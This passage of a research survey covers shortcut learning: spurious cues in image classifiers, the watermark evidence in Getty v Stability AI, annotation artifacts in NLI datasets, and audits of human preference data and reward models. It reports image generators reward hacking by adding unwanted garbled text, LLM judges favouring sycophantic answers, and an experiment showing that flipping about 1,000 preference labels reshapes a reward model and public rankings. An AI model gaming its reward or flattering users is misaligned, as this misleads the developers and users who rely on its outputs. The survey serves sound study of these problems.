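Because ImageNet doesn't record which pictures contain which cues, Li and colleagues also built a dataset in which they controlled two of them. Each picture shows a city car or a country car on a background, with another object beside it. In training, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95% of the time, so a city car usually stood in an alley next to something like a fire hydrant. They then tried methods that correct for labelled cues. The table gives one method's accuracy on the unusual pictures, calculated from the gaps that Li and colleagues report.

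| Cue labelled and corrected | Only the background is unusual | Only the object is unusual | Both are unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 86% | 28% |
| Background | 97% | 68% | 70% |
| Object | 58% | 97% | 58% |
| Both | 87% | 88% | 89% |

Correcting for the object alone made the network much worse on cars with an unusual background. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains this with a linear model that adds up the contributions of the cues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shape of the car adds 1 to the score for the correct answer. The background adds 1.2 if it matches the car and subtracts 1.2 if it doesn't, and the object adds or subtracts 1 in the same way. A car with a misleading background and a matching object scores 1 − 1.2 + 1 = 0.8, and the classifier gets it right because the object makes up for the background. If both mislead, the score is −1.2. Once the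 object's contribution is removed, any car with a misleading background scores −0.2. The classifier then gets pictures wrong that it used to get right, while the score for pictures in which both cues mislead rises from −1.2 to −0.2.

In this example the background looks more influential only because nothing offsets it, and the classifier gives it no more weight than before. Alavi proved that, in the linear model, correcting more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst-affected group, even though accuracy on other groups can fall. The table fits this, since the lowest figure in each corrected row is above 28%. Deep networks trained on synthetic and real images showed the same pattern.

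Many corrections train the model to ignore edits that should not change the right answer, such as a replaced background. According to Alavi's analysis, if a checking program wrongly approves an edit that alters the feature the model ought to use, the correction can teach the model to ignore that feature. In the most fragile case, when the training data has no noise, a single wrong approval is enough to cause this.

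On ImageNet the trade-off was smaller. Training on pictures with altered textures reduced the reliance on texture but raised the accuracy gain on watermarked cartons from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three pictures. Li and colleagues did better by training a separate final layer for each kind of edit and combining the layers according to the picture. In the car experiment, this cut the drop in accuracy on pictures where both cues were unusual from 69 points to 6. The method works only for shortcuts that someone has already listed.

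### Shortcuts learned without labels

The horse and carton classifiers learned from labelled categories, but many newer systems start from a network that learned from pictures without category labels. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found that these networks pick up shortcuts too. The team trained a COVID-19 detector on top of PubMedCLIP, a medical relative of CLIP, using chest X-rays from two collections. Its overall accuracy was 88.6%, and it made no mistakes on the collection from the US National Institutes of Health, which contained no COVID cases. On the other, more varied collection, it wrongly flagged 40% of the X-rays without COVID. The team also examined two COVID X-rays that looked alike to PubMedCLIP and traced the similarity to lettering that someone had added to both.

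General-purpose networks had similar flaws. CLIP treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner, and the accuracy of a truck classifier built on it fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when the researchers put a logo on every picture. Two other networks, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the truck itself, but in pictures of fish they responded to the people holding the fish. When the test included only pictures with people, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for one and from 83.1% to 75.6% for the other.

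Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this mainly to how the networks learn, and less to the data. CLIP learns to match pictures to captions, and writing in a picture often reveals the caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise different crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle is enough for that. The explanation is plausible, but CLIP was also trained on different pictures from the other two, so the comparison doesn't fully separate method from data. Whatever the cause, every system that developers build on a flawed network can inherit its shortcut.

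### Getty Images v Stability AI

A lawsuit produced an unusually full record of an artifact in a released product. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from text prompts. Getty complained, among other things, that some of the pictures contained imitations of its watermarks and those of its subsidiary iStock. *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the High Court of Justice's judgment, sets out which versions of the model did this and what both sides' experts thought was the cause.

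The experts agreed that the marks appeared because Stable Diffusion had trained on pictures that carried them. All versions trained on parts of LAION, and Stability admitted that one part, with about two billion pictures, included some 12.3 million from Getty. The experts said the model reproduced the mark without the photograph underneath probably because it had trained on many different pictures and captions that had only the mark in common. If a single watermarked picture had appeared over and over, they explained, the model would have memorised the whole picture.

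They added that the chance of a watermark depends on the prompt as well as on how common the mark is in the data. Getty's pictures made up less than 1% of that part of LAION, but they must have been far more common among pictures with certain kinds of caption. In September 2022 a message to Stability's chief executive warned that prompts containing "vector art" very often produced an iStock watermark. Another user reported a prompt that produced one in well over half the pictures.

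The court saw no evidence that anyone had filtered watermarked pictures out of the training data for version 1.1. From version 1.2 on, a filter removed pictures that a detector rated as more than 50% likely to have a watermark. Some got through, and the experts agreed that even the best filter would miss some. The judge reached these findings on real use in the UK:

- Versions 1.2 to 1.4, from August 2022, produced both Getty Images and iStock marks.
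- Versions 2.0 and 2.1, from late 2022, produced Getty Images marks, but there was no evidence of iStock marks.
- For SD XL and version 1.6, both released in 2023, there was no evidence of either mark in ordinary use.

Staff messages show that SD XL produced watermarks before its release. In February 2023 an employee wrote that a model in training still produced clear watermarks and that this was to be expected, since half of the data had them. In March another said that an early version of SD XL was making one "every other generation". These remarks are casual and may concern different versions, but they roughly fit a generator that matches its data. Stability then removed watermarked pictures from the training data. During this work the model began to put random furniture in its pictures, and one employee thought that this was somehow related to the "watermark killer", which would mean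 that suppressing one artifact had introduced another.

Getty won part of its trade mark claim on the basis of a few example pictures from versions 1 and 2, and the judge called her findings "historic and extremely limited in scope". To find that a version produced a mark, she needed only to be satisfied that at least one user in the UK had probably seen one. The remaining copyright claim failed because the model doesn't store or reproduce the photographs. Getty has appealed that ruling and, according to *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, was due to ask the Court of Appeal in November 2026 to find Stability liable for copyright infringement.

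### How often artifacts appear

Both sides in the case ran experiments, but neither could establish how often the model produces watermarks. Getty's team wanted to show that it could produce them, and used many of Getty's own captions as prompts. The experts agreed that this probably overstated how common watermarks were. Stability drew 1,000 prompts at random from a public collection of real prompts and made four pictures from each with four versions of the model. None had a watermark. The experts thought this probably understated the rate, because the collection may overrepresent artists.

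A thousand prompts is also a small sample. If 0.3% of such prompts gave a watermark within four tries, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 1,000. Users of DreamStudio, Stability's own website, had made 170 million pictures by October 2022, and at that rate more than 100,000 of them would have had watermarks. Stability held 243 million pictures made by DreamStudio users, which would have been better evidence, but its lawyers said that handing them over would be disproportionate and Getty didn't pursue them. The judge declined to estimate any probability.

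The model's overall watermark rate depends on what people ask for, so no single rate describes it. Random prompts produced no watermarks in Stability's test, one employee saw them in perhaps one in 20 to 25 architectural pictures, and some prompts produced them most of the time.

The other cases have similar limits. AI Weirdness picked out amusing cats from StyleGAN's output and didn't count the captioned ones, although 100,000 samples were available online. In newer studies, researchers often plant the artifact themselves. *MiMu* (2025) gave each of several ImageNet categories its own copyright-style word, such as "License" or "Private". *SwordBench* (2026) used ten categories, added each one's watermark during training, and then tested only the combinations in which a watermark lowered accuracy most. These designs are good for comparing remedies, but they can't show how common the problem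 is in ordinary datasets. The horse and carton studies do establish causes, because the researchers altered the watermark and the model's answer changed.

### From typical pictures to good ones

StyleGAN and the early versions of Stable Diffusion imitated the pictures in their training data. Developers also want pictures that people like, which requires a model of people's taste. An aesthetic predictor is a simple model of this kind, trained on pictures that people have rated. A network such as CLIP summarises a picture as a set of numbers, and the predictor uses them to estimate the rating that people would give it. Developers can use these estimates to choose training data. The Stable Diffusion documents cited in the Getty case list parts of LAION called "improved-aesthetics" and "aesthetics v2 5+", the second named after its minimum score. If the raters had an accidental preference, it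 would influence which pictures the generator saw, but the generator would still only imitate those pictures.

An image reward model has a more direct effect, because developers train the generator to raise its score. As with text, they usually build one from people's choices, here between two pictures made from the same prompt. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that many rewards for appeal and human preference use networks that, like CLIP, connect pictures with language. Others check whether the picture matches the prompt, for instance by running an object detector. Each reward covers only part of what makes a picture good, and the paper argues that this leaves it open to exploitation. For example, a detector used to check for three dogs may give full marks to three badly drawn ones.

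*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some reward models encourage a generator to add garbled text that nobody asked for. This is similar to the example of the captioned cats. The paper doesn't trace the cause, but there are two likely candidates. The pictures that people preferred may have contained text more often, as posters and advertisements do. Or the reward model may have inherited a strong response to text from a network like CLIP, in which case the preference data needn't contain the artifact. Comparing scores for the same picture with and without the text would show whether a reward model favours it, but separating the two causes would require changing the preference data or the underlying network.

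Unlike StyleGAN, a generator trained on such a score can raise that score by adding text to every picture. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) notes that stopping training early limits reward hacking in image generators without addressing its causes.

The developers who noticed the garbled text added a penalty for it. Their detector checks each picture separately, since it can recognise malformed text without a comparison. They also wanted to stop the generator from drifting towards photorealism, which is harder to penalise because a photorealistic picture may be what the user wanted. For this they compare each new picture with one that the original model, without reward training, makes from the same prompt, and penalise the shift. This method can't distinguish an unwanted shift from a real change in what people prefer, so someone still has to decide which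 shifts to penalise.

Both penalties cover faults that the developers had already seen. Such a remedy can reduce one fault without reducing another. In the carton study, training on watermarked pictures reduced the accuracy that ResNet-50 lost to watermarks from 25 points to 6, but its loss on pictures with altered textures stayed at 69 points.

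## Audits of datasets: what annotators' choices record

Accidental patterns in text are harder to spot than a watermark on a photograph, because each sentence can look normal by itself. Language researchers therefore test for them by hiding part of every example, training a model on the rest, and seeing whether it can still predict the label.

### Guessing the label from one sentence

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To build SNLI, a dataset of more than half a million examples, researchers showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph, called the premise. The workers wrote three sentences, called hypotheses: one that had to be true given the premise (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that had to be false (contradiction). The label describes how the two sentences relate, so it should be hard to guess from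 the hypothesis alone.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the words and word pairs of the hypothesis, a kind of check called a *partial-input test*. The classifier labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied texts, it scored about 53%, against a baseline of 35%.

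The clues came from the workers' habits. To contradict a caption, they often used "nobody", "no" or "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. To write something that had to be true, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". Neutral sentences tended to be longer, because workers added a reason or a purpose. The instructions probably encouraged some of this. They gave "There are animals outdoors" as a sample entailment of "Two dogs are running through a field", and both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most typical of entailments in SNLI. The problem is which sentences people wrote for each label, since these habits don't make any single label wrong.

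Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier on only the hypotheses from each of ten datasets. On six, it was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The largest gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people had written the hypotheses. In five other datasets, people had only judged existing sentence pairs. On three of those the classifier did no better than guessing the most common label, and on the other two it gained 5 to 7 points on the test examples.

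Preference data are closer to this second group, since annotators usually choose between answers that models wrote. But artifacts also occur in text that no person wrote. The classifier scored 86.6% on a dataset researchers had generated from templates, above the best published result of 80.6%. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found such artifacts in three inference datasets written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences worked much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that the models produce similar patterns.

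A high score on a partial-input test shows that the data contain a clue, but a model that sees the whole input may not depend on it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided SNLI's test examples into those their one-sentence classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three models given the whole input scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap supports this, but the classifier got every example in the second group wrong, so a model that gets 72.7% of them right must also make considerable use of the premise.

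A low score on a test that hides the premise can also be misleading, because the test cannot detect artifacts in how the premise and hypothesis match. In SNLI, for example, 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses contained only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

Deleting the easy examples doesn't solve the problem. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word will appear mostly in the other two classes and become a clue for them. Some easy examples also teach something true, such as that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the labels instead. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a method that gives less weight to examples that a hypothesis-only model can easily classify. This lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.20 points. A small drop is expected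 because SNLI's test examples contain the same artifacts as its training examples.

### Recognising who wrote an example

A few people often write most of a dataset, so their personal habits can become clues for a model as well. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined MultiNLI and two collections of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Adding the writer's identity to each example raised the accuracy of the language model BERT from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. A gain of 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA could have been due to chance.

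BERT could also identify who wrote an example from its text. One person had written 24% of OpenBookQA, and BERT identified that person's examples with an F1 score of 0.8. (F1 combines the share of a writer's examples that the model finds with the share of its attributions to that writer that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.) For the five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA, the scores were between 0.76 and 0.91.

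In their most telling experiment, Geva and colleagues kept some annotators' examples out of the training data. On OpenBookQA, they excluded five groups of five annotators who had each written few questions. Accuracy on the groups' questions was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. Results on the other two datasets were mixed.

The researchers also tested whether the excluded people had simply written harder questions. For each of the most productive writers, they moved 10% to 30% of that person's examples into the training data and removed an equal number of other examples. Accuracy on the person's remaining examples rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, on both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. If the questions had only been harder, a small sample of them shouldn't have helped so much. Accuracy on MultiNLI hardly changed, perhaps because it has 380 writers and about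 400,000 examples.

Geva and colleagues recommend testing models on annotators who contributed nothing to the training data. The advice applies to reward models too. Preference data may contain traces of when annotators joined or which model wrote an answer, and using those traces would raise a reward model's score on a test set drawn from the same collection.

### Finding what separates two answers

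A partial-input test can show that a clue exists without showing what it is. Researchers can then count words, but they have to guess which other features to check. Movva and colleagues developed a three-step method to find the features of preferred answers without listing candidates in advance.

The first step turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that summarises its meaning and style, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that breaks such numbers into a few features a person can name, then learns to rebuild the difference. Leaving out constants, it computes

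$$e_\Delta=e(y_1)-e(y_2),\qquad z=\text{keep-largest}(W e_\Delta),\qquad \hat e_\Delta=Vz$$

Training adjusts *W* and *V* to bring the rebuilt difference ê close to the real one. The list *z* has 32 entries, but only about four are non-zero for a typical pair, so each entry has to stand for a recurring difference. A positive entry means the first answer has more of the feature, and a negative one means the second does.

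The second step names the features. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers. Another model then reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer fits the description better. Movva and colleagues keep the description only if these marks correlate with the feature's values more than chance would explain. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed. The average correlation was only 0.33, so the names are rough, and Movva and colleagues advise reading examples before relying on a name.

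So far the method hasn't used the annotators' choices. It has listed what Movva and colleagues call *measurable preferences*, the features that differ between the paired answers in a dataset and that the dataset could therefore record a preference about. Developers can make this list before they pay for any labels.

The third step finds the *expressed preferences*, which are the features that predict the choice. For each feature *j* it fits

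$$P(y_1\text{ chosen})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell)$$

where ℓ is the difference in word count. Including ℓ keeps a feature from getting credit just because it makes answers longer. To make β easier to interpret, Movva and colleagues convert it into the average change in the predicted win rate between positive and negative values of the feature, with length held constant.

### What the preference datasets contain

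The seven datasets include votes on LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena), comments that Reddit users upvoted, and answers that recruited annotators rated. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions, because correctness might decide those choices and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. The results therefore concern open-ended conversations.

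To find out how much of the annotators' behaviour the named features explain, the paper compares the features with a reward model trained on the same choices, using AUC (area under the curve). Given one pair that the first answer won and another that the second answer won, AUC is the chance that the model gives the first answer better odds in the pair it won. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1, though no model can reach 1 if people choose inconsistently. Averaged over the paper's five main datasets, the features scored 0.672 and the reward model 0.766.

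| Dataset | Named features | Reward model | Share of the reward model's lead over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

A few nameable features predict the votes on LMArena almost as well as a 3-billion-parameter reward model does. But on HH-RLHF, the list of features leaves out most of what the reward model learned, so this kind of audit could overlook an important artifact there.

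The next table gives some of the expressed preferences.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold type) | +19 |
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | practical steps instead of advice about mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | optimistic, leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | stresses eco-friendly options | −34 |
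| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | gives a firm opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Reddit | anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | slang and informal language | +7 |

Some of these preferences are reasonable in context but could become bad general rules. HH-RLHF's annotators disliked uncertainty and clarifying questions, probably because they wanted an answer when one was available. A reward model could learn from this that uncertainty is always bad. Movva and colleagues point to earlier work in which training on HH-RLHF made models more overconfident.

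Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so to compare a feature across datasets, a language model marked which answer had more of it in 10,000 pairs from each. Flippant jokes raised an answer's win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Informality was popular on LMArena, but PRISM's annotators disliked it more than any other feature compared. They had come to discuss subjects such as abortion and religion, where a joke is more likely to annoy. Developers often mix such datasets. A reward model trained on the mixture may learn when jokes are welcome if the prompts give enough indication, but otherwise the preferences will partly cancel out.

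Movva and colleagues also tested whether they could change a reward model by changing a few labels. They swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 LMArena pairs, choosing those in which one answer most clearly refused and the other often contained unsafe material. A reward model trained on the original votes chose the right answer on 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a benchmark on which guessing scores 25%. One trained after the swaps scored 46.2%, and its accuracy in other areas didn't change measurably.

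This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the labels and the reward model's behaviour changed with them. It also shows how much influence a small group of similar pairs can have. However, voters probably did prefer the responses that didn't refuse, so the researchers overruled them instead of correcting a mistake. The same votes also affect public rankings of models. When Movva and colleagues recomputed LMArena's ratings with 1,000 swapped labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

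### Predicting the choice without the question

Movva and colleagues gave their autoencoder only the two answers, because adding the prompt barely improved a simple classifier. With embeddings of the answers alone, the classifier's average AUC was 0.717. It rose to 0.722 when the embeddings also covered the prompt, and to 0.726 with extra terms that combined the prompt with the answers.

This resembles the result on SNLI, where a model could often predict the label without reading the premise. If people judged mainly how well an answer dealt with the question, the question should matter for predicting their choices. But a model can detect headings or a confident tone without seeing the question, and the same is true of most of the features in the table above.

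But the comparison with SNLI is imperfect, because an inference label describes the relation between two sentences, whereas one answer can be better than another simply because it is clearer. Movva and colleagues also offer a more innocent explanation, that the classifier may be inferring the prompt from the answers and using it. If an answer begins by mentioning a trip to Rome for under $1,000, a reader can infer most of what the user asked.

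The classifier may also have been too simple. A classifier that adds up separate contributions can't easily learn that a list suits a recipe but not a condolence letter, unless it has terms that combine prompt and answer. Adding such terms raised the AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674. The reward model, which was given the prompt, reached 0.789 on the same dataset, but it was much larger and trained differently, so the prompt may not explain the gap. Removing questions with objective answers probably also made prompts look less important, since nobody can tell whether "42" is right without knowing the question. A better partial-input test would train the same reward model twice, with and without the prompts. Until someone does that, the small gain from adding the prompt is only a reason to suspect artifacts.

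### Whether people choose the same way twice

These audits treat each choice as a sign of something the annotator wants. But in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people sometimes have no preference and answer because the task requires it. They found 683 cases in PRISM in which one person had scored nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of these, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and in 44 of those 136, the prompt, answer and model were identical. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

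Wording also affected annotators' ratings. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version. Across prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent annotators add more than harmless noise, because the less consistent half rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The scale may partly explain the link between inconsistency and lower ratings, since someone who rates nearly everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Inattention is another possible explanation, although the inconsistencies also appeared among people who passed attention checks. Nobody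 has yet shown that removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

Scoring answers is also a different task from choosing between them. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their choices between pairs of answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be from 57% to 79%. Choices marked only "slightly better" were less consistent, and the researchers left them out when they tested models.

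*JudgmentBench* (2026) reports more favourable results. Its researchers prepared outputs of deliberately different quality, and annotators who compared two of them chose the better one 66.9% of the time. Comparing outputs worked better than scoring each one against a detailed list of criteria, and it took a median of 1.9 minutes instead of 4.7. The choices contain information about quality, but about a third of them favoured the worse output. When the content doesn't settle a choice, many people may rely on the same cue.

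### A liking for familiar text

One such cue may be how familiar an answer sounds. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like things they have met before and to trust text that is easy to read. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) looked for this tendency in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. It measured an answer's familiarity as the average log-probability per token assigned by a language model that had not yet had any preference training.

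In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, the more predictable answer tended to receive the higher helpfulness rating. In a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the helpfulness ratings, moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in predictability to one above it raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points, depending on the language model used to measure predictability.

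Zhang and colleagues then checked four more datasets, using 2,500 pairs from each and five language models. The preferred answer was the more predictable one in 56% to 61% of pairs in HelpSteer2, which people labelled. In a dataset of summaries, also labelled by people, the figure was 52% to 56%, and the lowest values are within sampling error of 50%. GPT-4 labelled the third dataset, and the fourth had mixed labels, so neither is good evidence about people's choices.

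A bias of this kind would make a model's answers less varied. Suppose the reward is the real quality of an answer plus α times its log-probability under the starting model. Putting this into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

If α is positive, the exponent is greater than 1, and among equally good answers the common ones gain probability at the expense of the rare ones. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one of their language models, but that number applies to the average per token, and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. For jokes of 20 tokens, the matching value is 0.57/20, or about 0.03. At β = 0.1 the exponent is then about 1.3, so a joke that the starting model produces ten times as often as an equally good one becomes 19 times as common. This effect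 is far weaker than if α were 0.57 in the formula, and it is weaker still for longer answers.

It is less certain that people were responding to familiarity. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that improbable text is often defective, so a test of whether readers dislike novelty has to hold quality fixed. Zhang and colleagues held correctness fixed, but two equally correct answers can differ in clarity. Their main comparison also didn't control for length, and long answers often have a higher average probability per token because the later words are easier to predict.

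In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform. They judged the AI answers less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred them in 60.4%. This suggests that annotators can prefer an answer even when it sounds artificial to them, although they answered both questions on the same screen, which may have influenced their judgments.

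### Tired annotators and different groups

Preferences may also depend on when people work and who they are. The evidence on fatigue is limited. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people as they labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, and agreement between the annotators fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became more common. This pattern suggests that they were repeating labels without paying close attention to the texts.

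In preference data, an annotator who keeps pressing the same button favours only one side of the screen, which adds noise if the software randomises the order of the answers. A study of sentiment labels can't show whether tired annotators also come to prefer answers that are quick to skim.

There is better evidence that groups of annotators differ in their preferences. Community Alignment records each annotator's country, age, gender, education and politics, and Movva and colleagues tested whether these changed how each feature of a response affected the annotator's choice. The preference for lists over prose varied with age, gender and education, and the effect of eco-friendly advice varied with country and politics. The average preference in a dataset therefore depends partly on whom its makers recruited, even if every annotator answers carefully.

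Annotators also differ from one another. Movva and colleagues estimated each feature's average effect and how much individual annotators vary around it. For eco-friendly advice, the average is −0.28 and the standard deviation is 0.22. If the individual effects follow a bell curve, about 10% of the annotators favour such advice. Developers can use these differences to personalise a reward model. Learning each person's taste for lists or prose from 16 conversations improved predictions for that person by about 1.1%.

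### Why a correlation doesn't identify the cause

Movva and colleagues attribute the eco-friendly result to advice that had little to do with the prompts. If irrelevance were the only cause, one might expect people of all political views to mark the advice down equally. The groups differed, so some annotators may also have disliked the subject. But the recorded choices still fit irrelevance alone, because annotators in this dataset wrote their own prompts. People with different politics may have asked about different things, which could have made the advice less relevant in some groups' conversations than in others.

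The +19 points for Markdown on LMArena have the same weakness, since the stronger models on the site may simply use more Markdown. The regression controls only for length, so the estimated effect of Markdown includes any other advantage that comes with it. If weaker models used the most Markdown instead, a real preference for it could fail to show up in the data.

Controlling for length also creates a problem, because adding useful detail to an answer usually makes it longer. With length held constant, the regression compares a detailed answer with an equally long one that has other content in place of the detail. A developer deciding whether to add the detail is usually choosing between a longer answer with it and a shorter one without it.

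More controls can rule out particular explanations. On LMArena, answers that avoided sexual content had a 14-point lower win rate, which might have been because annotators disliked refusals. Movva and colleagues therefore controlled for refusals, and separately removed every pair with an explicit refusal, 8.8% of the data. The effect remained, which rules out that explanation, but there may be others that nobody has thought to measure.

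Some people who labelled Community Alignment explained their choices, which gives limited evidence of why they preferred an answer. One who wanted a cycling route said that the list format made it easier to follow. In 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four features the autoencoder had found in the pair. But 33.3% matched at least one of four features that weren't active in the pair, so much of the agreement comes from loose matching. People are also often wrong about their own reasons. Researchers would need pairs edited to differ only in Markdown to find out whether annotators prefer Markdown itself.

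## Edited-pair tests of reward models and attempts to correct them

An edited pair can separate the effect of Markdown from the effects of whatever usually comes with it, as long as the edit changes nothing else. Testing a reward model takes hundreds of these pairs, so researchers usually have a language model do the rewriting. But language models tend to tidy up whatever they rewrite, which can introduce other differences.

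### Rewriting an answer twice

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used film reviews to demonstrate the problem. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change the opening letter and nothing else. One misspelled review had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o made it begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. This comparison alone would suggest that the reward model penalized opening vowels. But when GPT-4o rewrote the corrected review to begin with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6.

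The remedy is to ignore the original and compare the two rewrites, since both contain the rewriter's traces. If *y*⁺ is the rewrite with the feature and *y*⁻ the one without it, the estimated effect of the feature is the average difference in score:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r(x_i,y_i^{+})-r(x_i,y_i^{-})\big]$$

As Reber and colleagues added more typos to the vowel reviews, the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly wrong, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. They proved that the double rewrite gives the right average if the rewriter's side effects are the same, on average, whether it is adding or removing the feature, and if those side effects change the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. Typo correction fits these assumptions well, because GPT-4o corrects typos whether it is adding or removing the feature. Length is harder, because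 the rewriter has to find something to add when it lengthens an answer and decide what to drop when it shortens one.

For real reward models, double rewriting gave a much smaller estimate of the effect of length than comparing the average scores of long and short answers in a dataset. Reber and colleagues conclude that much of the reported "length bias" may come from the simpler comparison, because long answers in these datasets also differ in other ways. One reward model they tested was meant to correct another model's biases, including its bias towards length. They estimate that it had improved less than it seemed to, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

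### How often reward models and people disagree

Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to study five features: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (flattery of the user or excessive agreement). They prepared 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, those for vagueness were about language-technology research, and those for sycophancy expressed an opinion. Four open reward models, all trained on the same Skywork collection of preference pairs, scored the two versions of each answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also compared the two versions, acting as *LLM judges*, language models that choose between answers in place of a person.

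The study reports each model's *skew*, the share of pairs in which it prefers the version with more of the feature, and its *miscalibration*, the share in which its preference differs from the majority vote of three people. A good reward model should have low miscalibration and a skew that matches people's, which needn't be 50%.

On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, but the rate varied widely by feature. The models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% for the models and 20.9% for people. The disagreement rate exceeded 50% for both jargon and vagueness. For jargon, it would have been about 49% if the models' choices had been unrelated to people's, so the models did no better than chance.

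The results for jargon also show how an artifact might arise. In the training sample, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none. Yet when jargon was the main difference between two edited answers, people usually rejected it. This is probably because jargon in ordinary answers tends to accompany expertise, which people do like. A reward model trained on those answers has little chance to learn that people dislike the jargon itself. However, the two datasets involved different people and different questions. The models didn't favour jargon overall either. They scored the answer with jargon higher in 47.5% of edited pairs, but this was still much more often than people chose it.

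Two features fit the artifact explanation less well. One is structure, on which the models and people largely agreed, with miscalibration of only about 15%. The models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, while annotators preferred it in 65.5% of pairs in the training sample. This increase in skew is weak evidence that the models exaggerate the preference, because skew counts which version scores higher and ignores the size of the difference. A reward model that had learned exactly the right score gap for a 65.5% preference would still score the structured version higher in every pair that was otherwise equal.

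In the sycophancy pairs, people chose the more agreeable version about half the time, and the reward models did so slightly less often. But the reward models disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs. The LLM judges preferred the sycophantic version much more often, in roughly 75–85% of cases. These judges are general-purpose assistants, so their preference can't be traced to the Skywork data.

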